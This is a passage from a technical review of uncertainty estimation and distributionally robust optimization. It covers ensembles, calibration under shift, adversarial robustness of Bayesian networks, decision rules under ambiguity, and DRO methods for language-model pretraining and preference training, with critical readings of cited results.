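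Seligmann and colleagues compared each method's predictions on CIFAR-10 with the HMC samples of Izmailov and colleagues. Single SWAG and dropout posteriors came closer to HMC than the deep ensemble did, so we cannot conclude that ensembles work because they approximate the posterior well. HMC itself did badly on corrupted images, so closeness to it is a poor guide to performance under shift.

Seligmann and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, on the two text tasks and found that ensembles were no more accurate than their individual members and almost never better calibrated. They suspect that all members start from nearly the same weights and end at the same solution. This can't be the whole explanation, because their image ensembles also started from a shared pretrained network, with only the last layers different, and still helped. Because both text tasks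 used DistilBERT, the problem may be specific to that model. Variational inference on the last layer was the most accurate method on both tasks, but on the product reviews it was clearly more overconfident than ordinary fine-tuning.

### Does the ranking hold for large pretrained networks?

For networks trained from scratch, the 2019 ranking has held up. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 test with a different network, and deep ensembles again had the best accuracy, calibration and detection of foreign images. Dropout's ECE rose from 0.021 on clean images to 0.251 on images at the highest corruption level.

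The evidence is less clear for pretrained networks. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) reports that deep ensembles built on DINO, a family of pretrained image networks, were consistently more accurate than a single network and well calibrated on most datasets, but not on photographs of pet breeds. Dropout was often less accurate than a single network.

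The order can reverse with language models. In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) compared methods that leave the pretrained weights fixed and train an adapter, a small set of additional weights. In one test, they trained on school science questions and tested on exam questions in biology, computer science, chemistry, mathematics and physics. The table gives the ECE for two small models, first on familiar questions and then averaged over the five new subjects.

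| Method | 0.6 billion weights | 1.7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| One adapter | 0.209 / 0.306 | 0.105 / 0.237 |
| Ensemble of ten adapters | 0.175 / 0.260 | 0.100 / 0.233 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.056 / 0.142 | 0.042 / 0.139 |
| Variational inference on the adapter | 0.052 / 0.137 | 0.046 / 0.167 |

The methods' average accuracy on the new subjects differed by at most about two points, so the differences in ECE come mainly from confidence. Temperature scaling roughly halved ECE under shift, while the ensemble barely reduced it for the larger model.

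Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a case where temperature scaling did not improve calibration. They took 16 image encoders, half of them pretrained on satellite or aerial images, kept their weights fixed and trained a linear classifier on top of each. They added artificial cloud, sensor noise and motion blur to the test images. At the middle level of cloud, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%. Temperature scaling changed the expected calibration error (ECE) of the encoders pretrained on satellite and aerial images from 0.400 to 0.403.

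The two results are compatible. The single adapters were already badly overconfident on familiar questions, so the held-out data showed a large error, and correcting it also helped on the new subjects. The satellite classifiers had an average ECE below 0.04 on clean images, so T had almost nothing to correct, and nearly all their overconfidence appeared only on cloudy images.

Lehmann and colleagues also tried ensembles of five linear classifiers, which helped somewhat at the middle level of cloud. But for one encoder, the ensemble lowered the ECE by 0.026 at that level and raised it by 0.027 at the highest. This is a weak test of deep ensembles, since all five classifiers received the same features from one encoder and could differ only in how they weighted them. Replacing the linear classifier with a Gaussian process roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud but tripled the ECE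 on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108.

The evidence therefore supports ensembles of networks that can reach different solutions. It is much weaker for ensembles whose members share most of their weights, as they usually would if developers built the ensemble from a large pretrained model.

Rankings can also change with the test conditions. Lehmann and colleagues ranked their encoders by ECE on clean images and again under the middle level of cloud. The rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* (2026) adds that with small training sets, scores vary so much by chance that comparisons between two methods become unreliable.

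### Three scores that can disagree

A method can do well on accuracy under shift, calibration under shift or detection of foreign inputs without doing well on the other two. On ImageNet, dropout's confidence was closer to its accuracy than the ordinary network's, with less than half the ECE, but its predictions were worse overall by Brier score. In *VIKING* (2025), which introduces a variational method, deep ensembles predicted best but were not the best calibrated. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) reports a similar result on shifted California housing data, where a deep ensemble gave the true values the highest likelihood but a single network was best calibrated.

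Calibration and detection can come apart completely. With two classes, dividing the scores by T changes every confidence but never the order of the inputs by confidence. A detector that flags the least confident 5% of inputs will flag the same ones whatever T is. Temperature scaling can therefore repair a network's calibration without making it any better at detecting foreign inputs. (With more classes the order can change a little.)

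Good detection doesn't require an ensemble. Gillis and Trappenberg rate several single-pass methods that measure an input's distance from the training data as equal to the best at detection. These methods also need much less computation.

A developer who wants to hand doubtful cases to a person needs the network's confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones. Lehmann and colleagues tested this by rejecting the least confident 10% of predictions, and the gain in accuracy shrank to zero as the corruption became severe. Some of that decline was unavoidable, because when only 15% of predictions are right, as under the heaviest cloud, rejecting 10% of cases can raise accuracy to at most 16.7%, even if every rejected case is an error. But the networks were also making many of their mistakes with high confidence. A measure of how far their confidence ranking was from a perfect one, which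 would score zero, rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 at the middle level of cloud.

### Unfamiliar patients and bacteria

People often justify uncertainty estimates by their use in medicine, where a doctor can take over when the model is unsure. In 2020 Dennis Ulmer, Lotta Meijerink and Giovanni Cinà tested a wide range of methods on electronic health records. They checked whether the models were less certain about clinically realistic groups of patients who were absent from the training data. Almost none of the methods identified these patients convincingly.

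The network's architecture may be partly responsible. As an input moves away from the training data in a straight line, a ReLU network's scores eventually become linear functions of the distance. The gap between the two highest scores then usually keeps growing, and confidence approaches 100%. Averaging the predictions of several networks then lowers confidence only if the networks favour different answers.

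Ovadia and colleagues found a similar weakness with genetic sequences. They trained classifiers on ten classes of bacteria, then mixed in sequences from 60 others. The ensemble was the best method, but fewer than 65% of the predictions it made with at least 90% confidence were correct.

These methods signal doubt better when the input is damaged than when it is of an unfamiliar kind. Samplawski and colleagues added heavy noise to radiology images and asked a model yes-or-no questions about them. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model was confident in its wrong answers. Several Bayesian adapters made it much less confident in them, as did temperature scaling. However, the study compared uncertainty only on wrong answers, so a model that was unsure of everything would score equally well.

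The disagreement within an ensemble also depends on how developers build it. In a deep ensemble, all members train on the same data. *Lost in the Folds* (2026) notes that people who outline organs and tumours in medical images often reuse the networks from cross-validation as an ensemble instead. Each of those networks trained on a different part of the data, so their disagreement partly reflects which patients each one trained without.

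### Do Bayesian networks resist adversarial inputs?

An adversarial attack usually changes an input in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Against a BNN, the attacker has to use the average of this gradient over the posterior:

E_{w∼p(w|D)}[∇ₓ L(x, w)]

In 2020 Ginevra Carbone and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the average loss gradient over the sampled networks is zero in every direction that leads away from the data. They assume that natural images occupy a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values. The training data determine how a network behaves along this surface but not off it. Each sampled network still has a gradient pointing off the surface, but for every network whose loss rises in some direction, there is an equally probable one whose loss falls in that direction, so the gradients cancel when averaged.

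The proof assumes an infinitely wide network, enough data to cover the whole surface, a perfect fit to those data, a prior that favours no direction, and the exact posterior. No real BNN meets these conditions, and most of the approximations above stay close to one or a few solutions, which leaves much less variety to cancel.

Even if the conditions hold, a zero gradient does not make the prediction safe. Suppose every sampled network gives the right class a score of 3, or a probability of 95%. A change of size t in some direction off the surface adds 6t to the score in half the networks and subtracts 6t in the other half. At t = 0 the two effects cancel, so the gradient is zero. At t = 1, half the networks give the right class almost 100% and the other half 5%, so the average has fallen to 52%. An attacker can't use the gradient to find this direction, but a large enough step either way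 along it still lowers the average probability. Noise on dead pixels harms a BNN in much the same way.

Early experiments seemed to confirm that BNNs resist gradient attacks, but later re-evaluations, notably by Yunzhen Feng and colleagues in 2024, found that properly executed attacks succeed. Feng and colleagues successfully attacked networks trained with several approximations and with HMC, and traced some of the earlier results to conceptual and experimental errors. They also found that the networks' uncertainty did not reliably reveal the attacks. An attacker who knows that the system rejects uncertain predictions can search for an input that the sampled networks misclassify with high confidence.

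## Worst case or average: how the two methods differ and combine

DRO deals with uncertainty about which distribution the data will follow after deployment, while BNNs deal with uncertainty about which weights describe the relation between inputs and labels. Either kind of uncertainty can exist without the other.

Suppose a hospital has labelled millions of slides, including thousands that show a rare tumour. Networks drawn from the posterior will make nearly the same predictions for slides like these, but the slides don't show how common the tumour will be at the next hospital. Now suppose a factory photographs one product with a fixed camera and has labelled only 50 pictures. Next year's pictures will come from the same distribution, but many weight settings fit the 50 labels and disagree about new pictures.

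The two methods overlap when the sample is small, because a small sample leaves doubt about both the weights and the training distribution.

### An unknown share, two decision rules

In the two-model example, model 1 has an average loss of 0.10 + 0.80b and model 2 has 0.20 + 0.10b, where b is group B's share of future users. Suppose the developer does not know b.

A Bayesian gives b a probability distribution and picks the model with the lower expected loss. Both losses are linear in b, so only the mean of that distribution affects her choice, and she picks model 1 if the mean is below one seventh. She therefore picks model 1 if she is sure that b is 10%. She also picks it if she sees a 90% chance that group B disappears and a 10% chance that it makes up all the users, because the mean is still 10%. She does so even though, if group B did make up all the users, model 1's loss would be 0.90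 and model 2's would be 0.30.

A developer who applies the worst-case rule needs only the highest share she considers possible, because both losses rise with b.

| Range of b | Model 1, worst case | Model 2, worst case | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–12% | 0.196 | 0.212 | Model 1 |
| 5–20% | 0.260 | 0.220 | Model 2 |

The rules can disagree even when both developers accept the same range. If the Bayesian considers every share from 5% to 20% equally likely, the mean share is 12.5%. Her expected losses are 0.200 for model 1 and 0.2125 for model 2, so she picks model 1.

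An ordinary BNN does not address this question, because it predicts one label for one input at a time and does not use the future frequency of each kind of input. If a network could fit both groups well, the developer would not have to trade one off against the other. When she must make that trade-off, her belief about b has to come from outside the network.

### The case for averaging

Bayesians defend averaging as the only coherent way to decide. Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that anyone whose choices satisfy certain axioms acts as if maximising expected utility under a single probability distribution over the unknown facts. The usual preference for Ellsberg's urn of known composition violates these axioms, so a strict Bayesian regards it as a mistake.

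Averaging also uses how often each value of b occurs, which the worst-case rule ignores. Suppose records show that b was 5% in 99 of 100 earlier deployments and 20% in one. The mean is 5.15%, and the expected loss is 0.141 for model 1 and 0.205 for model 2. The worst-case rule still selects model 2 because of the one deployment at 20%, even though model 2's expected loss is about 45% higher.

The main objection to averaging is that a developer often has no such records and cannot defend any particular prior. Bariletto and Ho (2024) point out in *Bayesian Nonparametrics Meets Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization* that someone who averages treats a partly subjective distribution as if it were objectively known.

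Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2024), in *Decision Making under the Exponential Family*, describe a statistical problem called the optimiser's curse. Suppose two models both have a true loss of 0.20, and the developer's estimate for each is independently equally likely to be 0.18 or 0.22. If she picks the model with the lower estimate, that estimate will be 0.18 three times out of four. On average, she will therefore expect a loss of 0.19 but get 0.20.

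A Bayesian can reply that this bias disappears if the prior is right, because the posterior expected loss already allows for lucky results in the data. But this again raises the question of whether anyone can defend the prior. Dellaporta and colleagues' own example of the problem combines a small sample with an overconfident prior.

### The case for the worst case

Supporters of the worst-case rule value a guarantee that does not depend on a prior. If a clinic limits group B to 20% of its patients, the developer can guarantee an average loss of at most 0.22 with model 2, however likely each share within that limit is. With model 1 she can guarantee only 0.26. The Bayesian's expected loss of 0.200 is lower than both, but it is only as reliable as the Bayesian's belief about b.

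However, the range is also a judgement, and the decision can depend entirely on where it ends. With an upper limit of 14% the worst-case rule selects model 1, and with 15% it selects model 2. As with the choice of radius, the training data do not determine the range, and a developer who cannot defend a prior may find it just as hard to defend 14% over 15%, or the reverse. The rule also treats every share inside the range as equally relevant and ignores every share outside it.

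### Between the two rules

In 2005 the economists Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a rule that keeps the Bayesian's probabilities but gives extra weight to bad cases. Let R_p(f) be the expected loss of model f when the data follow distribution p, and let Π be the decision-maker's belief about p. She minimises

E_{p∼Π}[g(R_p(f))]

where g is increasing and convex, so that a rise in an already high loss counts for more than the same rise in a low one. Bariletto and Ho use g(t) = β exp(t/β) − β. A model is then as bad as a certain loss of

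β log E_{p∼Π}[exp(R_p(f)/β)]

This has the same form as a term in the KL dual, but the average is over whole distributions instead of single examples. The table gives each model's equivalent certain loss when b is equally likely to be 5% or 20%.

| β | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (plain average) | 0.200 | 0.213 |
| 1 | 0.202 | 0.213 |
| 0.1 | 0.217 | 0.213 |
| 0.01 | 0.253 | 0.215 |
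| Approaching 0 (worst case) | 0.260 | 0.220 |

The choice changes from model 1 to model 2 when β falls below about 0.14. The decision-maker now has to set β instead of picking one of the two extremes.

Bariletto and Ho apply the rule to training data. Their belief Π is a posterior over the distribution of the data, and its prior is a Dirichlet process, a standard prior over distributions. The developer supplies a guess p₀ and a number α, which sets how many observations the guess is worth. After n examples, the average distribution under the posterior is

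(α/(α + n)) p₀ + (n/(α + n)) P̂

Even minimising the plain average loss under this posterior can amount to ridge regression. Suppose the model is linear with weights w, the loss is the squared error, and the label and all the inputs are independent standard normal variables under p₀. The expected loss under p₀ is then 1 + ‖w‖², so minimising the average is the same as ERM with the ridge penalty (α/n)‖w‖². A squared penalty on the weights can therefore come from a prior over data as well as from a normal prior over weights.

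The developer draws many distributions from the posterior, each a random weighting of points from the data and from p₀. She computes the model's loss under each distribution, applies the convex function g to each loss, and trains the model by gradient descent on the average.

Bariletto and Ho tested this method on simulated data and on three real datasets about diabetes, wine quality and liver disorders. The method did better on average than both unregularised models and models with a penalty on the absolute values of the weights, and its results varied less from one training sample to the next. The tests covered only linear and logistic models and a simple estimate of a mean, and they leave deep networks to future work.

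The tests on real data involved no deliberate shift. The theory also focuses on the training distribution, since β has to grow with n for the method to converge to the best model for that distribution. A developer worried about group B's future share would need a belief about the deployment distribution, which this posterior does not provide. She would still have to choose p₀, α and g.

### Ambiguity sets built from a posterior

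Another approach uses the posterior to place ambiguity sets. The developer assumes the data follow some distribution P_θ from a known family, such as the normal distributions, and computes a posterior for θ. *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* puts a KL set around each P_θ, finds the worst-case loss in each set, and averages these losses over the posterior. For a small radius, the resulting average is approximately a weighted sum of the mean and standard deviation of the loss.

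Dellaporta and colleagues object that an average of worst cases does not correspond to any single worst-case distribution that the developer could inspect. It also requires averaging over both θ and the data, which takes many samples. They propose two alternatives that each give one ambiguity set:

- all distributions Q within a KL divergence of ε from the posterior predictive distribution, which is the average of P_θ over the posterior;
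- all distributions Q whose KL divergence from P_θ, averaged over the posterior, is at most ε.

The KL dual from before also applies to the set around the predictive distribution, with that distribution in place of P̂. The formula can fail when the predictive distribution has heavy tails, as it does even for normal data with unknown mean and variance under the usual prior. The set based on the average divergence avoids this problem.

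A simple case shows how the second set behaves. Suppose the data are normal with a variance of 1, and the posterior for their mean is normal with mean m and variance s². The average divergence of Q from P_θ is then

KL(Q, N(m, 1)) + s²/2

The set is therefore an ordinary KL set around N(m, 1) with radius ε − s²/2. Ten observations and a flat prior give s² = 0.1, so ε = 0.2 leaves a radius of 0.15. Two observations give s² = 0.5, so the radius would be negative and the set is empty. For a fixed ε, greater uncertainty about θ makes the set smaller. A cautious developer wants the opposite, so she has to raise ε when she has few data. Dellaporta and colleagues derive results on how large ε should be.

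On the newsvendor problem, the newer methods gave a better trade-off between the mean and variance of the cost than the earlier Bayesian DRO when the calculation used few samples. On a portfolio problem, they were faster and about equally robust.

Unlike a KL set around the training data, this set can cover values nobody has observed, because P_θ gives them positive probability. However, the developer has to choose the family of distributions, the prior and ε. A BNN cannot supply the posterior for a covariate shift, because it models the label for a given input, not how often each input occurs. A photograph classifier would also need a model of how often different photographs occur.

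### Mixing the worst case with the training average

Wang, Wang and Honorio (2023), in *Learning Against Distributional Uncertainty*, start from a Bayesian average with a Dirichlet-process prior and replace the guess p₀, which is hard to specify, with the worst distribution in an ambiguity set around the training data. The developer then minimises

v · (worst-case loss) + (1 − v) · (average training loss)

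with a weight v between 0 and 1. They describe v as a balance between robustness to unseen data and specificity to the training data.

If the training share of group B is 10% and the set allows up to 20%, the mixed loss is 0.18 + 0.08v for model 1 and 0.21 + 0.01v for model 2. The developer picks model 2 when v is above 3/7, or about 0.43. A worst-case rule with an upper limit of 10% + 10% × v would give the same losses. More generally, the mixture is DRO over a smaller set, in which each distribution from the original set is given weight v and the training data weight 1 − v. It therefore reduces the effect of an overly large radius but adds no new kind of protection.

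The three researchers prove that for every sample size some v makes the minimised objective an unbiased estimate of the lowest achievable loss, because on average DRO overestimates that loss and ERM underestimates it. The theorem does not give a way to find v, and an unbiased estimate of the loss does not imply a better model.

The tests used linear classifiers to distinguish pairs of similar handwritten digits, such as 1 and 7, over 100 random splits of the data. The mixture was the most accurate and ERM the least, and weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 gave similar results. The test digits came from the same collection as the training digits, so the experiment measures protection against sampling error. The developer still has to choose the radius and the cost of changing a label, and now also v.

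### A worst case over the weights

A developer can also let the adversary change the network's weights instead of the data. In *Optimal Transport Model Distributional Robustness*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2023) train a distribution over weights, such as a BNN's approximate posterior, so that the loss stays low for every distribution within a Wasserstein distance ρ of it. In practice, the algorithm draws a set of weights, moves them a short way in the direction that raises the training loss, and then updates the distribution to lower the loss at the moved weights. This favours regions of weight space where small changes raise the loss only slightly. With a single network and a suitable distance, the method is the same as sharpness-aware minimisation, a widely used training technique.

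The benefit was clearest for ensembles. An ensemble of five small networks reached 79.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100, against 77.7% for an ensemble trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, and the ECE fell from 0.136 to 0.043. The evidence is weaker for BNNs trained with variational inference. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 86.7% to 87.6% with one network, but the baseline's accuracy varied by 1.3 points over three runs. With a smaller network, the new method gave the correct labels slightly less probability than the baseline did.

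These tests used ordinary test images, and robustness to changes in the weights does not guarantee robustness to changes in the data. For example, the method does not solve the dead-pixel problem, because the weights of those pixels do not affect the training loss, so the adversary cannot raise the loss by changing them. The developer has to choose ρ and, for a BNN, also the prior and the family of approximate posteriors.

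### An ensemble with different assumptions about shift

The members of a deep ensemble differ because of their random initialisations, so their disagreement does not directly measure uncertainty about future data. In *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), Wang, Faza and colleagues train each member for a different amount of shift. Member i learns only from the highest-loss fraction δᵢ of each batch, which approximates training for CVaR. The fractions are evenly spaced from a chosen minimum, usually 0.5, up to 1, which is ERM. For each class, the method reports the lowest and highest probabilities any member assigns, and the width of this interval reflects epistemic uncertainty.

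In the two-model example, CVaR favours model 2 for fractions below 0.7, so of ten members with fractions from 0.5 to 1, four would resemble model 2 and six model 1. If the losses are logarithmic, the members would give the correct label a probability of 82% to 90% for group A and 41% to 74% for group B. The user can see from the wide interval for group B that predictions for it depend on what the developer assumed about the group's share.

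Wang and colleagues report that the method detects out-of-distribution data better than deep ensembles and other interval methods, and that it improves selective prediction in medical tasks. Training on the highest losses could make the ensemble members reproduce wrong labels, but the method withstood random label errors in their tests.

The developer still has to choose the minimum fraction. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026), which reimplements the method, uses 0.5 because that value did best in the original tests, not because of any expected shift. A lower minimum covers larger shifts but leaves few examples per batch and can make training unstable. At 0.5, no example gets more than twice its original weight, so training covers a rise in group B's share from 10% to 20% but not to 30%.

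## Both methods in language models

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. Developers first train it on a very large body of text (pretraining), then adjust it with example answers, people's preferences between answers, or rewards for correct answers (post-training). Researchers have applied DRO at each stage, mostly to decide which data should count for more. Bayesian methods are harder to apply because the models have billions of weights and produce sentences instead of labels.

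### What plays the part of a group

In pretraining, a group is usually a text domain, such as web pages, code or books. In post-training it can be a kind of task, a set of annotators with similar preferences, or a level of difficulty.

*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) describes three levels at which preference data can shift, which correspond to the kinds of shift in image and tabular data. The groups' shares can change (subpopulation shift), the prompts within a group can change (covariate shift), and people can come to prefer a different answer to the same prompt, which changes the label rule. Group DRO covers only the change in shares.

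### Choosing a pretraining mixture

The best-known use of DRO in pretraining is DoReMi, which Sang Michael Xie and colleagues published in 2023. It has three steps:

1. Train a small reference model on the domains in their default proportions.
2. Train a second small model with group DRO, using as each domain's loss the amount by which the model's loss exceeds the reference model's.
3. Average the domain weights over that training run, and train the large model in the ordinary way on data in those proportions.

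Xie and colleagues found the proportions using models with 280 million weights, then used them to train a model with 8 billion. When trained on the Pile, a public collection of text, the larger model had an average accuracy on downstream tasks 6.5 percentage points higher than with the default proportions. Because this gain is in average accuracy, DRO served here to find a good mixture rather than to protect against a shift.

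In 2024, Mayee Chen and colleagues compared several methods for choosing data mixtures, including DoReMi, and found that none consistently beat sampling equally from every group.

### Why subtract the best achievable loss

DoReMi compares excess losses because some text is harder to predict than other text. A good model can often guess the next token in a computer program, but no model can guess most of the next words in a poem. Plain group DRO would keep adding weight to poetry long after the model had learned what it could. The remedy is to minimise the largest regret, where the regret of a model θ on group g is

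regret_g(θ) = L_g(θ) − min_θ′ L_g(θ′)

The second term is the lowest loss that any model of the same kind can reach on that group alone. Suppose this is 2.90 for poetry and 0.90 for code.

| | Loss on poetry | Loss on code | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 3.00 | 1.50 | 3.00 | 0.60 |
| Model 2 | 3.05 | 1.00 | 3.05 | 0.15 |

The worst-loss rule selects model 1, which is slightly better on poetry and much worse on code. The regret rule selects model 2. When no model can improve on a group, the group's regret is close to zero, so the regret rule stops giving it weight.

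Nobody knows the lowest achievable loss on a domain, so DoReMi uses the loss of a small reference model instead. If that model does badly on a domain, DoReMi underestimates the domain's excess loss. AutoMixAlign, a 2025 method for preference data, trains a specialist model on each data source and compares the main model with the specialists. This is closer to the definition of excess loss but requires an extra model for every source.

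### Robust preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt. Let π_θ(y|x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) the probability under a frozen copy from before this training. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the margin is

m = β [log(π_θ(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π_θ(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x))]

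where β is a scale that the developer chooses. The loss is −log σ(m), with σ the sigmoid function, and σ(m) is the probability of the recorded preference that the model implies. Robust DPO replaces the average loss with the worst case over an ambiguity set 𝒰 around the preference data:

min_θ sup_{Q ∈ 𝒰} E_Q[−log σ(m)]

Earlier methods differ in what the adversary may change. According to Jian and Yang, two put a KL or Wasserstein set around the whole distribution of prompts, answers and labels, another lets the adversary change only the groups' shares, and two more deal with noise in the data. Their own method gives the adversary separate budgets for group shares, prompts and preferences.

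The budget for preferences shows what robustness adds. Suppose the adversary may reverse each recorded preference with probability up to r. Reversing it changes the loss from −log σ(m) to −log σ(−m), and the difference between these is exactly m. For a positive margin the worst-case loss is therefore

−log σ(m) + r·m

In plain DPO, widening the margin m on a pair always lowers its loss, even if the annotator made a mistake. With the added term, the loss is lowest when σ(m) = 1 − r. At r = 0.1, raising confidence in a recorded preference above 90% increases the loss.

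Jian and Yang also prove that the trained parameters approach the best ones at a rate of n^(−1/4), ignoring logarithmic factors, where n is the size of the smallest group. Halving this bound on the parameter error takes 16 times as many examples from that group. The proof assumes a log-linear model, which is much simpler than a neural network.

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) lets the adversary change only the preferences. It starts from a graded preference q, the estimated probability that people prefer the first answer, which a developer can get by averaging several votes. With a χ² radius ρ, the adversary can move q by up to √(ρq(1 − q)) in either direction, and always moves it against the model's current preference. This adds one line of arithmetic per pair, which is negligible computation.

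With ρ = 0.1, a 70% preference can fall to 55.5%, and the model learns to be 55.5% confident. A 60% preference can fall to 44.5%. Because the range then includes 50%, the model with the lowest worst-case loss gives each answer a probability of 50%, and a vote of six to four has no effect on training. If there is only one vote, q is 0 or 1 and the adversary cannot change it, so the method is the same as plain DPO.

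Kim and colleagues tested the method on Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-weight model, using the UltraFeedback preference data. They simulated noise by reversing preferences with a fixed probability. The table shows the percentage of the new model's answers that a reward model scored above the preferred answer in the data. DrDPO is an earlier robust method.

| Preferences reversed | DPO | DrDPO | New method, ρ = 0.008 | New method, ρ = 0.1 |
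|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 29.4 | 32.6 | 27.2 |
| 30% | 28.2 | 29.1 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| 60% | 21.8 | 21.4 | 22.0 | 24.1 |

The new method with a large radius did best under the heaviest noise, but at 30% noise both baselines outperformed the method at every radius tested. At 60% noise, more than half of the preferences are reversed, so the training data favour the wrong answer and a method that learns less from them has an advantage.

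A second test used a model of 8 billion weights to write reward functions for a maternal health programme in India. With clean preferences, plain DPO won 55.0% of comparisons and the new method won 35.3%. With 30% noise, plain DPO won 45.0% and the new method won 63.9%. Reversing labels should not nearly double the new method's win rate, so these results probably contain a lot of random variation.

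### Weighting reasoning problems by difficulty

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common way to train models to reason with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each problem, and a program checks them. GRPO scores each answer by subtracting the average reward for that problem from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation. It then makes answers with positive scores more likely. If one of four answers is right, it scores 1.73 and each wrong answer scores −0.58.

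Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) combined GRPO with group DRO in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*. Their groups are levels of difficulty, based on how often at least one of eight attempts at a problem succeeds, so nobody has to label the problems. A problem moves to another group as the model improves. They tested two methods separately.

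The first keeps a running average of each group's training loss and multiplies the group's scores by a weight that grows exponentially with that average. This is not strictly worst-group training, because when every answer to a problem is wrong, all its scores are zero and a larger weight does not change them. Impossible problems therefore have little influence, much as they would under a regret objective. Early in training, the weights favoured problems that the model could solve more often than the typical problem.

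The second method changes how many answers the model writes for each group, keeping the average at four, and leaves the scores unchanged. If the gradient noise for group g has variance v_g, the best number of answers is proportional to √v_g. With two equally common groups whose variances are 1 and 9, the rule gives 2 and 6 answers. The average noise falls from (1/4 + 9/4)/2 = 1.25 to (1/2 + 9/6)/2 = 1.00 for the same total number of answers.

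Panaganti and colleagues trained three Qwen3 base models on about 14,000 mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of test problems for which at least one of eight answers was right.

| Weights in the model | GRPO | Reweighted scores | Reallocated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| 4 billion | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| 8 billion | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

The gains are 5 to 7 percentage points; the paper's headline figures of 9% to 13% are relative. The paper measures them on standard benchmarks using each run's best checkpoint, which tends to inflate every method's results. The benchmark closest to a distribution shift was GPQA, a set of hard science questions, where models trained on mathematics gained 1 to 5 points in average accuracy. In a smaller test on the MATH benchmark, accuracy on the worst group rose from 33.9% to 39.6%.

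The study comes from Tencent, which develops its own language models. However, Panaganti and colleagues call the study exploratory and used models from another company, Alibaba, so it is not evidence that Tencent trains its own products this way.

### Following the worst source during training

Difficulty groups come from the model's own results. When the groups are separate datasets, the developer needs another way to tell which one the model currently does worst on, because each training step measures the loss only on the dataset it used. Re-evaluating the model on all the others would slow training.

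In *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training*, Zang, Dong and colleagues (2026) treat this as a bandit problem, in which a player learns only the pay-off of the option they pick. Their sampler keeps a running average of each source's recent losses and adds a bonus that grows the longer the source goes unused. It then trains on the source with the highest total. The bonus ensures that the sampler returns to every source from time to time, which matters because the worst source changed often, on average 20 to 41 times per 1,000 steps depending on the type of training.

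The method's "regret" is the worst-source loss during training minus the lowest worst-source loss that any single model could reach. Despite the title, the method therefore subtracts the same number from every source's loss, not each source's own best achievable loss. This does not change which source is worst, so a source that is difficult for every model can still take up most of the training.

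The table compares the method with uniform sampling. Each cell gives accuracy on the worst source, followed by the average over sources, in percent.

| Training | Model | Uniform | New sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers | Qwen2.5-7B | 27.2 / 39.4 | 28.5 / 37.9 |
| Example answers | Llama3.1-8B | 22.1 / 26.0 | 24.2 / 25.3 |
| DPO | Qwen2.5-3B | 76.8 / 80.5 | 79.3 / 81.6 |
| DPO | Llama3.2-3B | 73.8 / 81.1 | 77.4 / 81.9 |
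| GRPO, puzzles | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.9 / 29.0 | 21.8 / 28.7 |
| GRPO, common sense | GLM4-9B | 77.9 / 84.1 | 84.9 / 87.7 |

Worst-source accuracy rose in all six settings, but average accuracy fell in three of them. Many of the gains could be due to chance. The accuracies for GLM4-9B are all multiples of 1/86, which suggests that its worst category had only 86 test questions and that the 7-point gain came from six questions. Zang and colleagues repeated the Qwen2.5-3B comparison three times and found a gain of 2.6 ± 1.0 points.

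They also ran AutoMixAlign, which does use regret against specialists. The better of its two versions beat the new sampler with Qwen2.5-3B (80.3% on the worst source) and practically tied with it on Llama3.2-3B (77.4%). The new sampler needed much less compute, since it requires no specialists and took 21.9 seconds per step, the same as uniform sampling.

The experiment tested the models on the kinds of task they had trained on, so it measures how evenly a model learns its sources, not how well it performs on new ones. The theoretical guarantee assumes convex losses, and even then the remaining gap shrinks as T^(−1/4) after T steps, so halving it takes 16 times as many steps.

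### Reweighting parts of an answer

An answer to a mathematics problem may contain many routine steps and one where the model goes wrong. In *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026) therefore let the adversary reweight segments within answers. They split each answer at tokens to which the model assigned low probability, compute the average loss of each segment, and apply a KL or χ² set to those losses.

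The model is Llama3-8B, trained on 10,000 mathematics problems. The test shifts are changes in prompt format, language, difficulty or subject. The baseline is the same reinforcement learning method without DRO.

| Test | Baseline | χ² set | KL set |
|---|---|---|---|
| School problems (GSM8K) | 73.2 | 78.7 | 77.3 |
| Same problems, different prompt format | 74.4 | 79.5 | 77.4 |
| Same problems in Spanish | 66.0 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
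| Competition problems (MATH-500) | 18.0 | 22.4 | 18.8 |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 26.3 | 27.3 | 26.3 |

The χ² version gained most on the school problems, which are closest to the training data, and least on the Spanish ones, so DRO seems to have improved mathematical reasoning in general more than it protected against a change of language. The difference on the competition problems is 22 questions out of 500, from a single training run. Training took 16% to 17% longer.

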